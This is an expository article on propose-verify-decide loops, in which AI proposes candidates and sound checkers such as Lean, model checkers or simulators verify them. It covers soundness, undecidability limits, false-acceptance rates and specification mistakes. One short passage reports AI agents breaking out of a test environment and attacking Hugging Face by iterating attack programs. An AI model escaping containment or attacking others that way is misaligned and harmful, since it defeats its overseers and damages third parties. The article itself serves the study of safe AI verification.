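# Propose-verify-decide loops: using proof checkers, model checkers and simulators to extend what AI can safely do

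## What a propose-verify-decide loop is

A propose-verify-decide loop is a way to get useful work from an AI model without relying on the model to be right. The model proposes candidates, such as proofs, programs, designs or actions. A separate program checks each candidate against precisely stated requirements and accepts or rejects it. People write the requirements and decide what to do with the candidates that pass.

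Propose-verify-decide loops interest people who work on AI safety because models now write proofs and software faster than anyone can read them, and nobody can yet inspect a model well enough to vouch for its output. If a small, well-understood program can evaluate that output, people may be able to use a very capable model for work they could not otherwise entrust to it. How far this is possible depends on the loop's four parts. The model is the *proposer*, and the program that evaluates its candidate outputs is the *checker*. People set the *specification*, which is the statement a candidate must satisfy, and the *decision rule*, which determines what happens after a pass, a fail or an "unknown".

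### One sorting routine, from start to finish

Suppose a programmer wants a short routine that puts three numbers in ascending order. *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels* (Ullrich and Hack, 2024) gives a specification with two clauses: no output number exceeds the next one, and every value occurs in the output exactly as often as in the input. Without the second clause, a routine could pass by overwriting all three numbers with one of them.

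The proposer may use only one kind of step, the compare-and-swap, which looks at two positions and exchanges their contents if they are in the wrong order. It proposes a routine that compare-and-swaps positions 1 and 2, then positions 2 and 3. The checker runs this routine on all six orderings of 1, 2, 3. Four come out right, but 3, 2, 1 becomes 2, 3, 1 after the first step and 2, 1, 3 after the second, which is not ascending. The checker rejects the routine and returns 3, 2, 1 as a *counterexample*, a concrete case in which the candidate breaks the specification. The counterexample also shows what to fix, since the largest number has reached the end but the other two are still in the wrong order. The proposer adds a third step, which compare-and-swaps positions 1 and 2 again, and all six orderings come out right.

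Six runs are enough because the routine contains no constants. It can only compare its inputs with one another, so it handles 7, 8, 9 the same way as 1, 2, 3, and swapping two equal numbers does not change the output.

The programmer still has to decide whether to use the routine. The specification doesn't cover speed or whether two records with equal keys keep their original order, which some programs need. Under a sensible decision rule, the programmer might use a routine that passes verification in a private script immediately, but have someone review it before adding it to a shared library.

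*Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes AlphaDev, a Google DeepMind system that writes sorting routines one processor instruction at a time and is rewarded for correct output and speed. Its routine for sorting three numbers had 17 instructions, compared with 18 in the best human benchmark, and its shortest routine for five numbers had 42, compared with 46. The researchers translated the routines into C++ and submitted them for review to LLVM, a widely used compiler project, which added them to its standard library. For five numbers, the researchers themselves chose a 43-instruction routine over the shortest one because it made for more efficient C++, which the instruction count did not measure.

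### Why nobody has to trust the proposer

The loop's guarantee depends on the checker being *sound*, meaning that it never accepts a candidate that violates the specification. Kang and Kim (2026) state the consequence formally in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*. Let $a$ be a problem, $w$ a candidate answer, and $R(a,w)$ a check that always finishes with yes or no. The proposer offers $w_1, w_2, \ldots$ and the loop answers "yes" at the first $w_k$ for which $R(a,w_k)$ holds. A "yes" then guarantees that $\exists w\, R(a,w)$ is true, with $w_k$ as the evidence. The argument assumes nothing about the source of the candidates, which could be a capable model, a dishonest one or a random number generator.

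A better proposer makes the loop faster. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence (2026)* also distinguishes speed from correctness. Soundness guarantees that every accepted answer is correct, while the proposer's use of the checker's feedback determines how quickly accepted answers accumulate. If each round of independent guessing succeeds with probability at most $q$, then $K$ rounds succeed with probability at most $1-(1-q)^K$. At $q = 1\%$, a hundred rounds give at most about a 63% chance of success. A proposer that learns from each counterexample can do much better.

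Soundness guarantees nothing about the candidates a checker rejects, so a program that rejected everything would be sound but useless. A loop that gives up usually hasn't proved that no answer exists, since the next candidate might have been correct. The next section covers the limits of what checking can settle.

The loop is useful because finding an answer can be far harder than checking one. Mankowitz and colleagues had to work through roughly $10^{32}$ programs to prove that no three-number routine is shorter than 17 instructions, which took more than three days even with shortcuts. Checking any one of our three-step routines takes six runs. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, compares this difference to finding a needle in a haystack, where the search is long but anyone can recognise the needle. He estimates that 300 lines of Python are enough to check a proof that a program meets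 its specification, even when both the program and the proof are too long to read.

A *certificate* is an object that is hard to find but easy to check, and whose existence implies the property someone wants. *GPU-Accelerated Search and Certification of Bounded Indistinguishability in Finite Kripke Semantics (2026)* separates finding certificates from checking them. It uses a graphics processor to search for small structures in which a logical formula fails. A slow, simple evaluator that shares no code with the search then confirms each one, so readers don't need to audit the search.

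The loop still requires trust in its *trusted base*, which is everything that must be right for a pass to mean what people take it to mean. For the sorting routine, this includes the program that runs the tests, the processor, the specification and the argument that six orderings cover every input. Ullrich and Hack extend that argument to machine code in which comparing and moving are separate instructions, but there it misses inputs with equal numbers. For example, suppose a routine for two numbers sets the first one aside and leaves a zero in its place. If the first number is smaller, the routine puts it back. If it is larger, the routine moves the second number into the first position and puts the first number in the second. This sorts 1, 2 and 2, 1 correctly, but given 5, 5 the routine does neither and returns 0, 5. A checker that tries only distinct numbers would accept this routine,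 so for code of this kind the checker is not sound unless its inputs include ties.

A check can also correctly pass something that people do not want. In July 2026, AI agents broke out of an OpenAI test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Kang and Kim argue that those agents ran the same loop that produces mathematical proofs when they proposed attack programs, ran each against the target, and kept what worked. The checks were accurate, but the problems were the agents' goal and what they were able to do once an attack worked, which is why deciding is a separate role from checking.

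### Three kinds of checker

A *proof assistant* is software that checks each step of a formal proof. The best known is Lean, whose *kernel*, a small program at its centre, makes the final check. If a proof passes, the theorem follows from the stated definitions and axioms. In the sorting case, the theorem could cover lists of every length, which no set of runs could do. Lean's reference manual describes a command that prints the axioms behind a theorem. Three standard axioms are harmless, and a gap in the proof shows up as an extra one. Even under the manual's strictest procedure, users must still trust several things, including Lean's logic, the kernel's implementation of it, and the match between the formal statement and what people meant. *Type Checking in Lean 4* adds the compiler to that list when someone runs a program they have proved correct.

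A *model checker* explores the possible behaviours of a formal model and, if it finds one that violates the specification, reports it. Suppose two copies of the sorting routine run at the same time on the same three memory cells, which hold 3, 2, 1. Copy A reads the first two cells and prepares to swap them. Copy B then runs from start to finish and leaves 1, 2, 3. When copy A writes its prepared values, the cells hold 2, 3, 3, and the number 1 is lost. People rarely think of this order of events, but a model checker finds it by trying the orders systematically. A pass means the tool found no violation in the formal model, within whatever bounds it explored. Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London, recalls feeding a communication protocol to the model checker SPIN as a student and getting back a run that broke the specification. The run showed a mistake in either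 the protocol or the specification, and a person had to work out which.

A *simulator* runs a candidate in a model of the world and reports what happens. If the routine steered a robot arm that sorts parcels, the simulator would run the arm through many imagined parcels. A pass means that no failure occurred in the runs tried. If the arm fails on one layout in a thousand, 500 random runs will still show no failures about 61% of the time. The real warehouse may also differ from the simulated one. Ordinary software tests run the real program, but they also try only a sample of cases. When Mankowitz and colleagues applied AlphaDev to a routine for unpacking stored data, they judged correctness on 80 inputs chosen to cover common uses, without an argument like the six-orderings one to show that those inputs were enough.

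"It passed" can mean very different things, and the difference is largest between tests and proof. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean* that a general-purpose AI model translated zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean and got the translation to pass the test suite. The model then proved the code correct for every possible input.

### What "beyond training data" can mean

People often say that these loops let AI go beyond its training data. This can mean three different things, and each needs its own evidence.

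A propose-verify-decide loop can produce a *new result*, something nobody had written down. AlphaDev found that one step in a standard sorting routine computes the smallest of three numbers when the smallest of two would do, because an earlier step has already put the other pair in order. Mankowitz and Michi (2023), in *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms*, say the move looks like a mistake. A reviewer might well have rejected it, but the checker showed that the routine worked. The checker could not show that the result was new, so someone has to search the existing literature.

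It can also mean a *new skill*, something the model could not do before. A loop can yield new results without any learned skill. Ullrich and Hack used a classical search with no trained model, which ran about a hundred times faster than AlphaDev's search on an ordinary notebook computer. They also proved a new lower bound: sorting four numbers in their instruction set takes at least 20 instructions. Showing a new skill requires testing the model before and after training.

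It can also mean *safe use in a new setting*. The compression library is an example, since zlib itself is old and the gain is a guarantee about inputs no test had tried. By contrast, the 80-input routine was new and about three times as fast as the human benchmark, but its tests gave little assurance about inputs unlike those 80. This third meaning matters most to anyone deciding what a model may safely do, and it is easy to mistake a claim about either of the other two for a claim about this one.

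### A short history

Separating search from checking is a much older idea than language models. In 1967 Nicolaas de Bruijn began Automath, a formal language in which a program could check whole mathematical theories. In 1972 Robin Milner built LCF, a proof checker at Stanford that stored entire proofs and ran out of memory. According to Gordon's *From LCF to HOL*, Milner fixed this in the successor system at Edinburgh by keeping only the theorems and making them a protected data type that only the rules of inference could create. Users could then write search procedures as elaborate as they liked. A faulty procedure might fail to find a proof, but it could not create a false theorem, so a design meant to save memory also provided a general method for using untrusted proposers.

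The small trusted part could still be wrong. Gordon's system, HOL, descended from LCF. Its rules for introducing definitions seemed obviously correct, but two users independently noticed that they could introduce contradictions, and the developers had to add conditions. Lean's developers now guard against implementation errors by encouraging alternative kernels. According to slides from Lean (2026), there are versions in several programming languages, and disagreements between them expose bugs.

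A second line of work aimed to produce programs from specifications. *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (Arnania, Kobaladze and Sanikidze, 2025) traces it to Cordell Green, who in 1969 treated writing a program as proving a theorem of the form $\forall x\, \exists z\, R(x,z)$, meaning that for every input $x$ there is an output $z$ that stands in the required relation to it. The proof yields the program, but searching for the proof of anything complex needed heavy human guidance. Later methods used a solver to guess a program from a few examples, used a checker to find an input on which the program failed, and added that input to the examples. A later section gives the algorithm.

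Language models supplied the missing proposer. Leonardo de Moura introduced Lean in 2013, and it is now the most popular proof assistant, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof used Lean to reach silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Peterman Post's *Creator of Lean* compares Lean's role to scaffolding for a game the AI could play. By November 2025, according to Tegmark, AI could take a specification written by people and produce a program with a valid proof in 82% of cases in the verification language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. Donaldson dates a step change in formal proof to the models of late 2025. In October 2026 OpenAI published more than 700 mathematical manuscripts from a model it had given roughly 4,000 problems. Many of the manuscripts, but not all, came with Lean proofs.

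## Judging whether a question suits the loop

The first questions to ask before building a loop are whether people can state the goal formally, whether a program can check a candidate in bounded time, and whether one good candidate is enough. Sorting three numbers meets all three conditions. The specification has two clauses, a check takes six runs, and the programmer needs only one routine that works. "Make this essay more persuasive" fails the first condition, because nobody can define persuasiveness precisely enough for a program to test it.

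Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, chose problems with answers that are hard to find but easy to check for HorizonMath, a benchmark of 113 mostly unsolved problems. Some problems require an exact formula for a number that people can so far only approximate. Others require an object nobody has found yet, or a construction that beats the best published one, such as a denser packing. Every answer has to be an explicit object, not a written argument. They also left out problems that standard algorithms can solve, since those don't need an AI proposer. Most leading models scored under 10%, but two of them together produced six new results.

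A quick check may not fully settle a question. HorizonMath accepts a formula if its value matches the known digits, up to 20 of them. A match is strong evidence but not a proof, so Wang and colleagues treat such formulas as conjectures until someone proves them. They also use a language model to screen out forbidden shortcuts, so part of their checker can make the mistakes a language model makes. Checking a construction is more conclusive, because a program can test every property the object needs to have.

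A formal statement can also fail to capture the goal it was written for. *h1* (2026), a paper on automated theorem proving, lists several such defects in a collection of formally stated open problems. One statement was meant to express a version of the four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which concerns shapes that resemble a sphere. It left out a standard condition that distinct points can be separated from each other, so it also covered strange spaces for which the conjecture fails for uninteresting reasons. A proof assistant would correctly accept a proof about the wrong spaces. If experts can't agree on whether a formal statement captures their question, the question isn't ready for a loop.

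The time limit matters because a check that might run forever can't reject anything. For example, "does this program stop within a million steps?" is a usable check, but "does it ever stop?" is not. When a checker runs out of time, the loop can reject the candidate and move on. This may lose some correct candidates, but that is a much smaller problem than accepting wrong ones. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) point out in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that the proposer can usually make up for the lost candidates by producing more.

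### One example or no exceptions

Whether one good candidate is enough depends on the logical form of the goal. Let $R(a,w)$ again be the check of candidate $w$ for problem $a$. Logicians distinguish two kinds of statement:

- A $\Sigma_1$ ("sigma-one") statement has the form $\exists w\, R(a,w)$: some $w$ passes the check. A single passing $w$, called a *witness*, settles it.
- A $\Pi_1$ ("pi-one") statement has the form $\forall w\, R(a,w)$: every $w$ passes the check. If there are infinitely many possible $w$, no list of passed checks settles it, and only a proof can.

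"This program has a security hole" is a $\Sigma_1$ statement, and a working attack is its witness. Its negation, "This program has no security hole", is $\Pi_1$. One working attack refutes the negation, but it could still be false after a million attacks have failed.

Kang and Kim use this difference to explain why the loop suits mathematics better than security. A mathematician wants to know that a proof exists, so a failed search wastes only computing time. But a defender wants to know that no attack exists, and may keep relying on the system after a failed search as if the search had ruled out attacks.

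Many engineering goals combine the two forms. For example, "some program sorts every list" has the form $\exists w\, \forall x\, R(w,x)$, where $R(w,x)$ means that program $w$ correctly sorts list $x$. Running $w$ on a sample of lists can't establish that it sorts every list. But people can ask the proposer for both a program and a proof that it is correct. The goal then becomes "there is a pair $(w,p)$ such that $p$ proves $w$ correct", which is $\Sigma_1$ because a proof assistant can check any one pair in finite time. The verified compression library in the previous section is such a pair.

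### What a better proposer cannot change

Kang and Kim prove a result they call *Proposer Independence*, which limits how much we can learn from the loop's failures, even when the proposer is very good. For example, if the best attacker in the world finds no way into a system, there may still be one.

Let $Y = \{a : \exists w\, R(a,w)\}$ be the set of problems that have an answer. Let $\pi(a,k)$ be the proposer's $k$-th candidate for problem $a$, and let $b(a)$ be the number of candidates it may try. Any program that always returns a result can serve as the proposer or set the budget. The loop $H$ checks $\pi(a,1), \ldots, \pi(a,b(a))$ in order, answering "yes" as soon as one passes and "no" if they all fail. As in the previous section, $H(a)=\text{yes}$ guarantees that $a\in Y$. The set $Y$ is *undecidable* if no program can correctly determine, for every problem, whether it has an answer.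 In that case, $H$ answers "no" on infinitely many problems in $Y$. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church proved in 1936 that some natural sets are undecidable. The set of statements provable in ordinary arithmetic is one of them, and under mild conditions so is the set of programs that some input can break.

If the loop wrongly answered "no" on only finitely many problems, someone could list those problems in a table and change their answers to "yes". The corrected loop would then sort every problem correctly, which is impossible if $Y$ is undecidable. This argument holds however good the proposer is.

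Removing the budget doesn't help either. If the proposer eventually offers every possible candidate, the loop will find an answer if one exists, but it will run forever if none does. Someone watching can't tell a hopeless search from one that is about to succeed. A better proposer finds more answers within a given budget, which can be very valuable, but failing to find an answer still doesn't prove that none exists.

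The theorem is weaker than it may sound, because infinitely many errors could still be a tiny share of all problems, and they might all be on problems nobody cares about. A failed search by a strong attacker is still evidence of safety, though not a guarantee, and the theorem gives no way to work out how strong that evidence is.

A more basic objection is that real computers are finite. A machine with $n$ bits of memory has at most $2^n$ states, so in principle a program could check them all. Kang and Kim accept this but reply that $n$ is in the billions, so no defender could finish. Complete searches do work when the problem is small enough, as in the AlphaDev researchers' search for a shorter three-number sorting routine. A builder who wants to show that something doesn't exist should ask whether a search can cover every case. If it can't, the loop needs to look for a proof instead.

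### Where a proof of safety leaves the risk

Undecidability means that no single method can judge every program, but it is still possible to prove that a particular program is safe. The usual way is to find an *invariant*, a property that holds at the start, that every step preserves, and that rules out a violation. Suppose a cart starts at position 0 on a track, and its controller allows a move only if the new position is between 0 and 10. "The position is between 0 and 10" is true at the start and stays true after every allowed move. This proves, without simulating any runs, that the cart stays on that stretch of track in all of its infinitely many possible runs, however long they last.

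Looking for a proof that a program is safe is a $\Sigma_1$ task, so the loop suits it. The search can still fail, because an unsafe program has no valid safety proof and some safe programs have none within a given set of axioms. Kang and Kim conclude that engineers should design a system containing an AI agent so that a safety proof exists before they deploy it, rather than build it first and hope to find one later.

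A proof also leaves some risk behind. Kang and Kim name four places where it can remain:

- The checker might accept something that isn't a proof. Developers have found and fixed bugs of this kind in Lean's kernel, which a later section covers.
- The theory, meaning the axioms and rules behind the proof, might contain a contradiction. It would then prove everything, including false claims of safety.
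- The mathematical definitions might not match what people mean. The formal definition of "violation" could leave out a kind of harm they care about.
- The *schema*, which links the symbols in the proof to things in the world, might be wrong. If the cart's wheels slip, its real position can differ from the position in the proof.

The risk from the theory is easier to accept than the others. Suppose a theory proved a program safe when some input broke it. The theory could also prove that the input breaks the program, by following the calculation, so it would contradict itself. So for a safety proof of this kind, the theory only has to be consistent. Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency, so people have to assume it. But every proof in the theory relies on the same assumption, which mathematicians have studied for a century. The schema,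 however, differs between deployed systems, and an attacker can test it directly. Kang and Kim trace the failure in the July 2026 incident to the schema.

### How many tries the loop needs

A question can have the right logical form and still require too many tries to be practical. By the formula in the previous section, $k$ independent tries that each succeed with probability $p$ give at least one right candidate with probability $1-(1-p)^k$. For a 95% chance, the loop needs about $3/p$ tries, which is 300 when $p$ is 1% and three million when $p$ is one in a million. Low values of $p$ are common on hard problems. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), an early study of repeated sampling, reports problems on which 1% or fewer of a model's answers were correct.

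The formula can be far too optimistic when people put in an average success rate. Suppose that on each try a model has a 54% chance of solving any problem in one half of a set and no chance of solving any in the other half. Its average success rate is 27%, so the formula predicts 96% success after ten tries. In fact, ten tries solve nearly all of the first half and none of the second, so success levels off at about 50%. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports the same pattern for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small and now old model. It solved problems from a mathematics benchmark 27% of the time on average, but the success rate after ten tries, calculated from its rates on individual problems, was only 61%. It almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

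Adding a second model may not help much, because models tend to get stuck on the same problems. When Iyengar combined Llama-3-8B-Instruct with another small model, Gemma-7B, the gain was 1.6 percentage points, compared with the roughly 5 expected if their failures had been independent. Before committing to a large budget, a builder should try a sample of the actual problems and measure the success rate on each.

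Some loops have to get through several stages. Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues (2025), in *The 4/δ Bound*, model a pipeline with four. The AI model writes a program, gets it to compile, finds the invariants needed to prove it correct, and passes a final check by an automatic logic solver. Each attempt at a stage succeeds with probability $\delta$, and a failure means trying the same stage again. A stage then takes $1/\delta$ attempts on average, so the four stages together take

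$$\mathbb{E}[\text{attempts}] = \frac{4}{\delta}.$$

At $\delta = 0.5$ that is 8 attempts, and at $\delta = 0.1$ it is 40. Individual runs vary a lot around the average. In simulations at $\delta = 0.1$, the slowest 1% took about 97 attempts or more.

The calculation assumes that $\delta$ is above zero, the same at every stage, constant over time, and independent of what happened before. The paper reports more than 90,000 trials that match the formula, but these were random numbers drawn from the same mathematical model. No language model was involved, so the trials confirm the arithmetic but give no evidence about real pipelines. Dantas and colleagues acknowledge that a model's success rate may drift as its context fills up, and that a weak result at one stage may make the next one harder.

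A more serious problem is that, in the model, a program that compiles never returns to the writing stage. If that program contains a bug, no invariant can prove it correct, so $\delta$ is zero from then on and the pipeline never finishes. A real loop has to be able to go back and rewrite the program, but the $4/\delta$ formula doesn't account for this step.

Stages also differ in difficulty. If each attempt at stage $i$ succeeds with probability $\delta_i$, the average total number of attempts is $1/\delta_1+1/\delta_2+1/\delta_3+1/\delta_4$, so a single stage that succeeds 1% of the time adds 100 to the average, however easy the others are.

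Anyone using the model to set a time limit should avoid the paper's formula for long runs, which bounds the chance of needing more than $k$ attempts by a constant times $(1-\delta)^k$. The pipeline is unfinished after $k$ attempts exactly when fewer than four of them have succeeded, and the chance of that is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{3}\binom{k}{i}\delta^i(1-\delta)^{k-i}.$$

At $\delta=0.5$ and $k=20$ this is about 0.13%, while the paper's bound is below 0.001%. A time limit based on that bound would cut off far more runs than expected.

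### How many wrong candidates get through

So far the checker has been perfect. Now suppose that it passes every right candidate but also passes a wrong one with probability $e$. If a share $p$ of all candidates is right, the share of passes that is right is

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)e}.$$

Suppose a checker passes every right candidate and one in 10,000 wrong ones, and it is given a million candidates. If one candidate in 1,000 is right, 1,000 right candidates pass along with about 100 wrong ones, so about 91% of the passes are right. If only one candidate in a million is right, about 100 wrong ones still pass but only one right one does, so about 1% of the passes are right, even though the checker hasn't changed.

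| Share of candidates that are right | Tries for a 95% chance of a right one | Share of passes that are right, if $e$ = 1/10,000 | Largest $e$ for 99% of passes to be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | 99% | 1 in 9,800 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | 91% | 1 in 99,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | 1% | 1 in 99 million |

Harder problems need more tries, and each try gives another wrong candidate a chance to pass, so a checker that works well on easy problems can be useless on hard ones. As a rule of thumb, for 99% of passes to be right, the rate at which the checker passes wrong candidates has to be about a hundred times smaller than the proposer's success rate.

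More tries can't fix this. Iyengar gives a formula for a loop that submits one of its passing candidates at random. If $s = p+(1-p)e$ is the chance that a candidate passes, the chance of submitting a right answer after $N$ tries is

$$\frac{p}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right).$$

As $N$ grows, the part in brackets approaches 1 and the result approaches $p/s$, the share of passes that are right. This ceiling hardly matters for small budgets. If $e$ is 1 in 10,000 and the loop gets a hundred tries, it does at most one percentage point worse than it would with a perfect checker.

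The effect also appears in practice. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, had human experts review solutions to mathematics problems that an automatic checker had passed. On problems where a pass took two attempts, 28% of the passing solutions were wrong. The figure rose to 35% for three or four attempts and 49% for five to eight. Language models acting as judges caught far fewer of the errors, so a team relying on them would have greatly overestimated its checker.

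One remedy is to make the checker stricter. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system for olympiad problems that accepts a written proof only if language models approve it in all 16 judgments. In a test on 300 proofs, lowering the requirement to 14 of 16 raised the false acceptance rate from about 1% to 17%. Requiring all 16 approvals rejects more correct proofs, but the system can keep working on those.

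Adding more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on one mathematics benchmark were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. Taking a majority of nine judgments instead of one made the judges slightly more likely to accept wrong answers, but on a set of difficult science questions it improved the final results by up to 4.8 percentage points. Multiplying the error rates of several judges won't reliably give the error rate of the group, which needs to be measured directly.

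A sound checker avoids the problem because $e=0$, so every candidate that passes is correct, no matter how rare correct candidates are. This is the main reason to use a proof assistant for very long searches. The guarantee covers only the formal statement, though. If the statement has a loophole, a long search is more likely than a short one to find it, and every candidate that uses it will pass.

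The error rate $e$ also depends on the proposer. Iyengar found that, among programs that failed a thorough set of tests, a simpler set had passed 1.5% of those from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from the much stronger GPT-4o. A team that upgrades its proposer should therefore measure $e$ again. A lower $e$ doesn't make a weak proposer safer, though. Stroebl and colleagues found that a larger share of weaker models' passing programs were wrong, because those models wrote so few correct ones.

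Stroebl and colleagues also worked out when the loop should stop. They gave each correct program a value of 1 and each wrong program that passed the checker a value of −4, and did not count computing time against the result. For all four models they tested, the best limit was five tries or fewer. The models solved the easy problems early, and after that a program that passed was increasingly likely to be wrong. If a wrong answer does enough harm, the best number of tries is zero, and people should improve the checker before running the loop.

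## Writing the specification

Even a perfect checker can pass a wrong candidate if the specification is wrong, because it compares the candidate only with the written specification, not with what people meant by it.

Suppose $I$ is the set of candidates that people would accept if they fully understood them, and $S$ is the set that satisfies the specification. The specification is *too weak* if $S$ contains something outside $I$, and *too strong* if $S$ leaves out something in $I$. People usually notice a specification that is too strong, because the loop keeps rejecting good candidates or never finishes. One that is too weak is harder to notice, because a bad candidate that satisfies it passes just as a good one would.

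*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) uses 182 small Dafny programs whose formal specifications don't match their English requirements. Dafny verified all 182, which shows that a verifier doesn't detect this kind of mismatch. The result isn't an error rate, because the people who built the set picked cases that would verify.

People therefore have to test the specification themselves, before the loop runs:

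1. State the intent in ordinary language, including which inputs can occur and what must stay unchanged.
2. Formalise it, using definitions that other people have already reviewed wherever possible.
3. Try cases with known answers. The specification should accept the good ones and reject the bad ones.
4. Look for trivial solutions, such as an empty output, a constant, or a program that does nothing.
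5. Have someone else read every definition and say what it means, without help from the author.

### Sorting a list of any length

Suppose the intent is to sort a list, and the first formal version requires only that the output $y_1, \ldots, y_m$ be in order, meaning $y_i \le y_{i+1}$ for every $i$ from 1 to $m-1$. An empty output satisfies this specification because it has no neighbouring items to compare. A program that ignores its input and always returns an empty list would therefore pass, and a proof assistant would accept a proof that it passes on every input.

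The obvious repair is to add "and contains the same items", but there are several ways to formalise that phrase. The table shows whether five versions of the specification accept or reject possible outputs for the input 3, 1, 3.

| Output | In order | In order, same length | In order, same distinct values | In order, same length and distinct values | In order, each value equally often |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
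| empty | pass | reject | reject | reject | reject |
| 0, 0, 0 | pass | pass | reject | reject | reject |
| 1, 3 | pass | reject | pass | reject | reject |
| 1, 1, 3 | pass | pass | pass | pass | reject |
| 1, 3, 3 (correct) | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |

Only the last version, which matches the specification of the three-number routine, rejects all four wrong outputs. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a way to automate this kind of test. The method starts from inputs with known correct outputs, which the specification should accept. It then replaces each correct output with a wrong one and measures the share of wrong outputs that the specification rejects. The five versions score 0, 2, 2, 3 and 4 out of 4 by this measure. The test doesn't require a sorting program, so it can be run before the loop starts.

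The score depends on the choice of wrong outputs. Without 1, 1, 3 in the table, the fourth version would have had full marks. The correct output matters too, because it catches specifications that are too strong. If the first clause had required each number to be *smaller* than the next, the specification would have rejected 1, 3, 3.

Careful reading doesn't always find these gaps. Lahiri describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote for finding the items two lists share. It required every item in the output to appear in both lists, with no repeats, and expert reviewers labelled it "strong". An empty output satisfies it even when the lists have items in common. An automated test found the missing requirement that every shared item appear in the output.

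### Fermat's Last Theorem with a zero in it

A specification can also go wrong because a familiar word has a slightly different formal meaning. Kevin Buzzard, a formalisation expert at Imperial College London, gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog Xena. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ satisfy $a^n+b^n=c^n$ when $n$ is 3 or more. Buzzard writes two lines of Lean that seem to state this:

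$$\forall\, a, b, c, n \in \mathbb{N},\quad n \ge 3 \rightarrow a^n + b^n \ne c^n.$$

Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false. Lean's natural numbers $\mathbb{N}$ include 0, and $0^3+0^3=0^3$. The statement has to require that $a$ and $b$ are positive. Excluding only the case where all three numbers are zero would still allow $0^3+1^3=1^3$.

This specification is too strong, so no proof of it can pass. The main drawback is a wasted search, which a builder can reduce by asking the proposer to also look for a disproof. A capable model would find the zeros almost immediately.

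A false statement does more damage as an assumption, because anything follows from a contradiction. Suppose a robot arm's specification is "if the parcel weighs less than 2 kg and more than 5 kg, the arm does not drop it". No parcel meets this condition, so every control program satisfies the specification, including one that drops everything. The search for trivial solutions should therefore include the assumptions, and the specification's author should be able to name at least one realistic situation in which they all hold.

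### Statements that run to thousands of lines

Anyone who knows Lean can read two lines and spot the zero. A statement is much harder to read when it depends on concepts that nobody has formally defined before. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, contains over 100,000 definitions. Buzzard considers them trustworthy because human experts check them carefully. But Mathlib doesn't yet cover everything needed to state the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry. In November 2026, a draft of the statement alone relied on more than 10,000 lines of additional code.

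The classification of finite simple groups is a similar case. It lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, including 26 exceptional ones called sporadic groups. The AI company Axiom produced a Lean proof of it in November 2026. The file containing the theorem imports more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, and Buzzard estimates that about 5,600 of them are crucial to what the theorem means. He had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. He thinks the best evidence that the theorem is stated correctly is that Axiom's system proved it.

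That is real evidence, but it rules out some mistakes better than others. If a slip in a definition left a sporadic group off the list, the theorem would be false and no proof would pass. If a slip made a definition too broad, so that it covered groups it shouldn't, the theorem would be weaker and easier to prove. A successful proof is little evidence against that kind of error, so someone still has to read the 5,600 lines.

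Sometimes the formal statement isn't meant to match the paper's main result. Buzzard reports that of the 290 theorems with Lean code in OpenAI's October 2026 release, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI said only that the code accompanied the papers, but a reader who assumed that Lean had checked the main theorem would be wrong in roughly one case in eight. One of these papers proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. theHigherGeometer (2026), a reader of Buzzard's post, suspects that the code for a paper on the homotopy hypothesis is another such case.

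### A correct theorem with a different written proof

*Autoformalisation* means using AI to translate ordinary mathematical or technical language into a formal language, and it has become fast. Hales recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took people about 20 work-years. In September 2026, Anthropic's AI agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing 13 million lines of Lean.

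Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that two tasks go by the same name. In the first, the AI gets a theorem already stated correctly in Lean, along with a written proof, and has to produce a formal proof that Lean accepts. In the second, the AI has to translate a whole text so that every definition, statement and argument keeps its meaning. Success at the first task doesn't imply success at the second, because the formal proof can use a different argument from the written one.

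They illustrate this with the theorem that $x^3-x^2-x+1 \ge 0$ whenever $x \ge -1$. The written proof factorises the expression as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$ and claims that both factors are non-negative. But the correct factorisation is $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, and $x-1$ is negative when $x$ is below 1. When a user asked ChatGPT-6 to write this argument as a Lean proof, it used the correct factorisation, and Lean accepted the result even though the written proof was wrong.

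Their main example is OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. One step bounds the solution $N^{-1}F$ of a simpler equation in terms of its input $F$. If $\|G\|_{C^m}$ is the largest size that $G$ and its derivatives up to order $m$ reach, the written paper and the closest Lean theorem give

$$\|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \le C_m\|F\|_{C^{m+4}} \quad\text{and}\quad \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \le K_m\|F\|_{C^{m+5}}.$$

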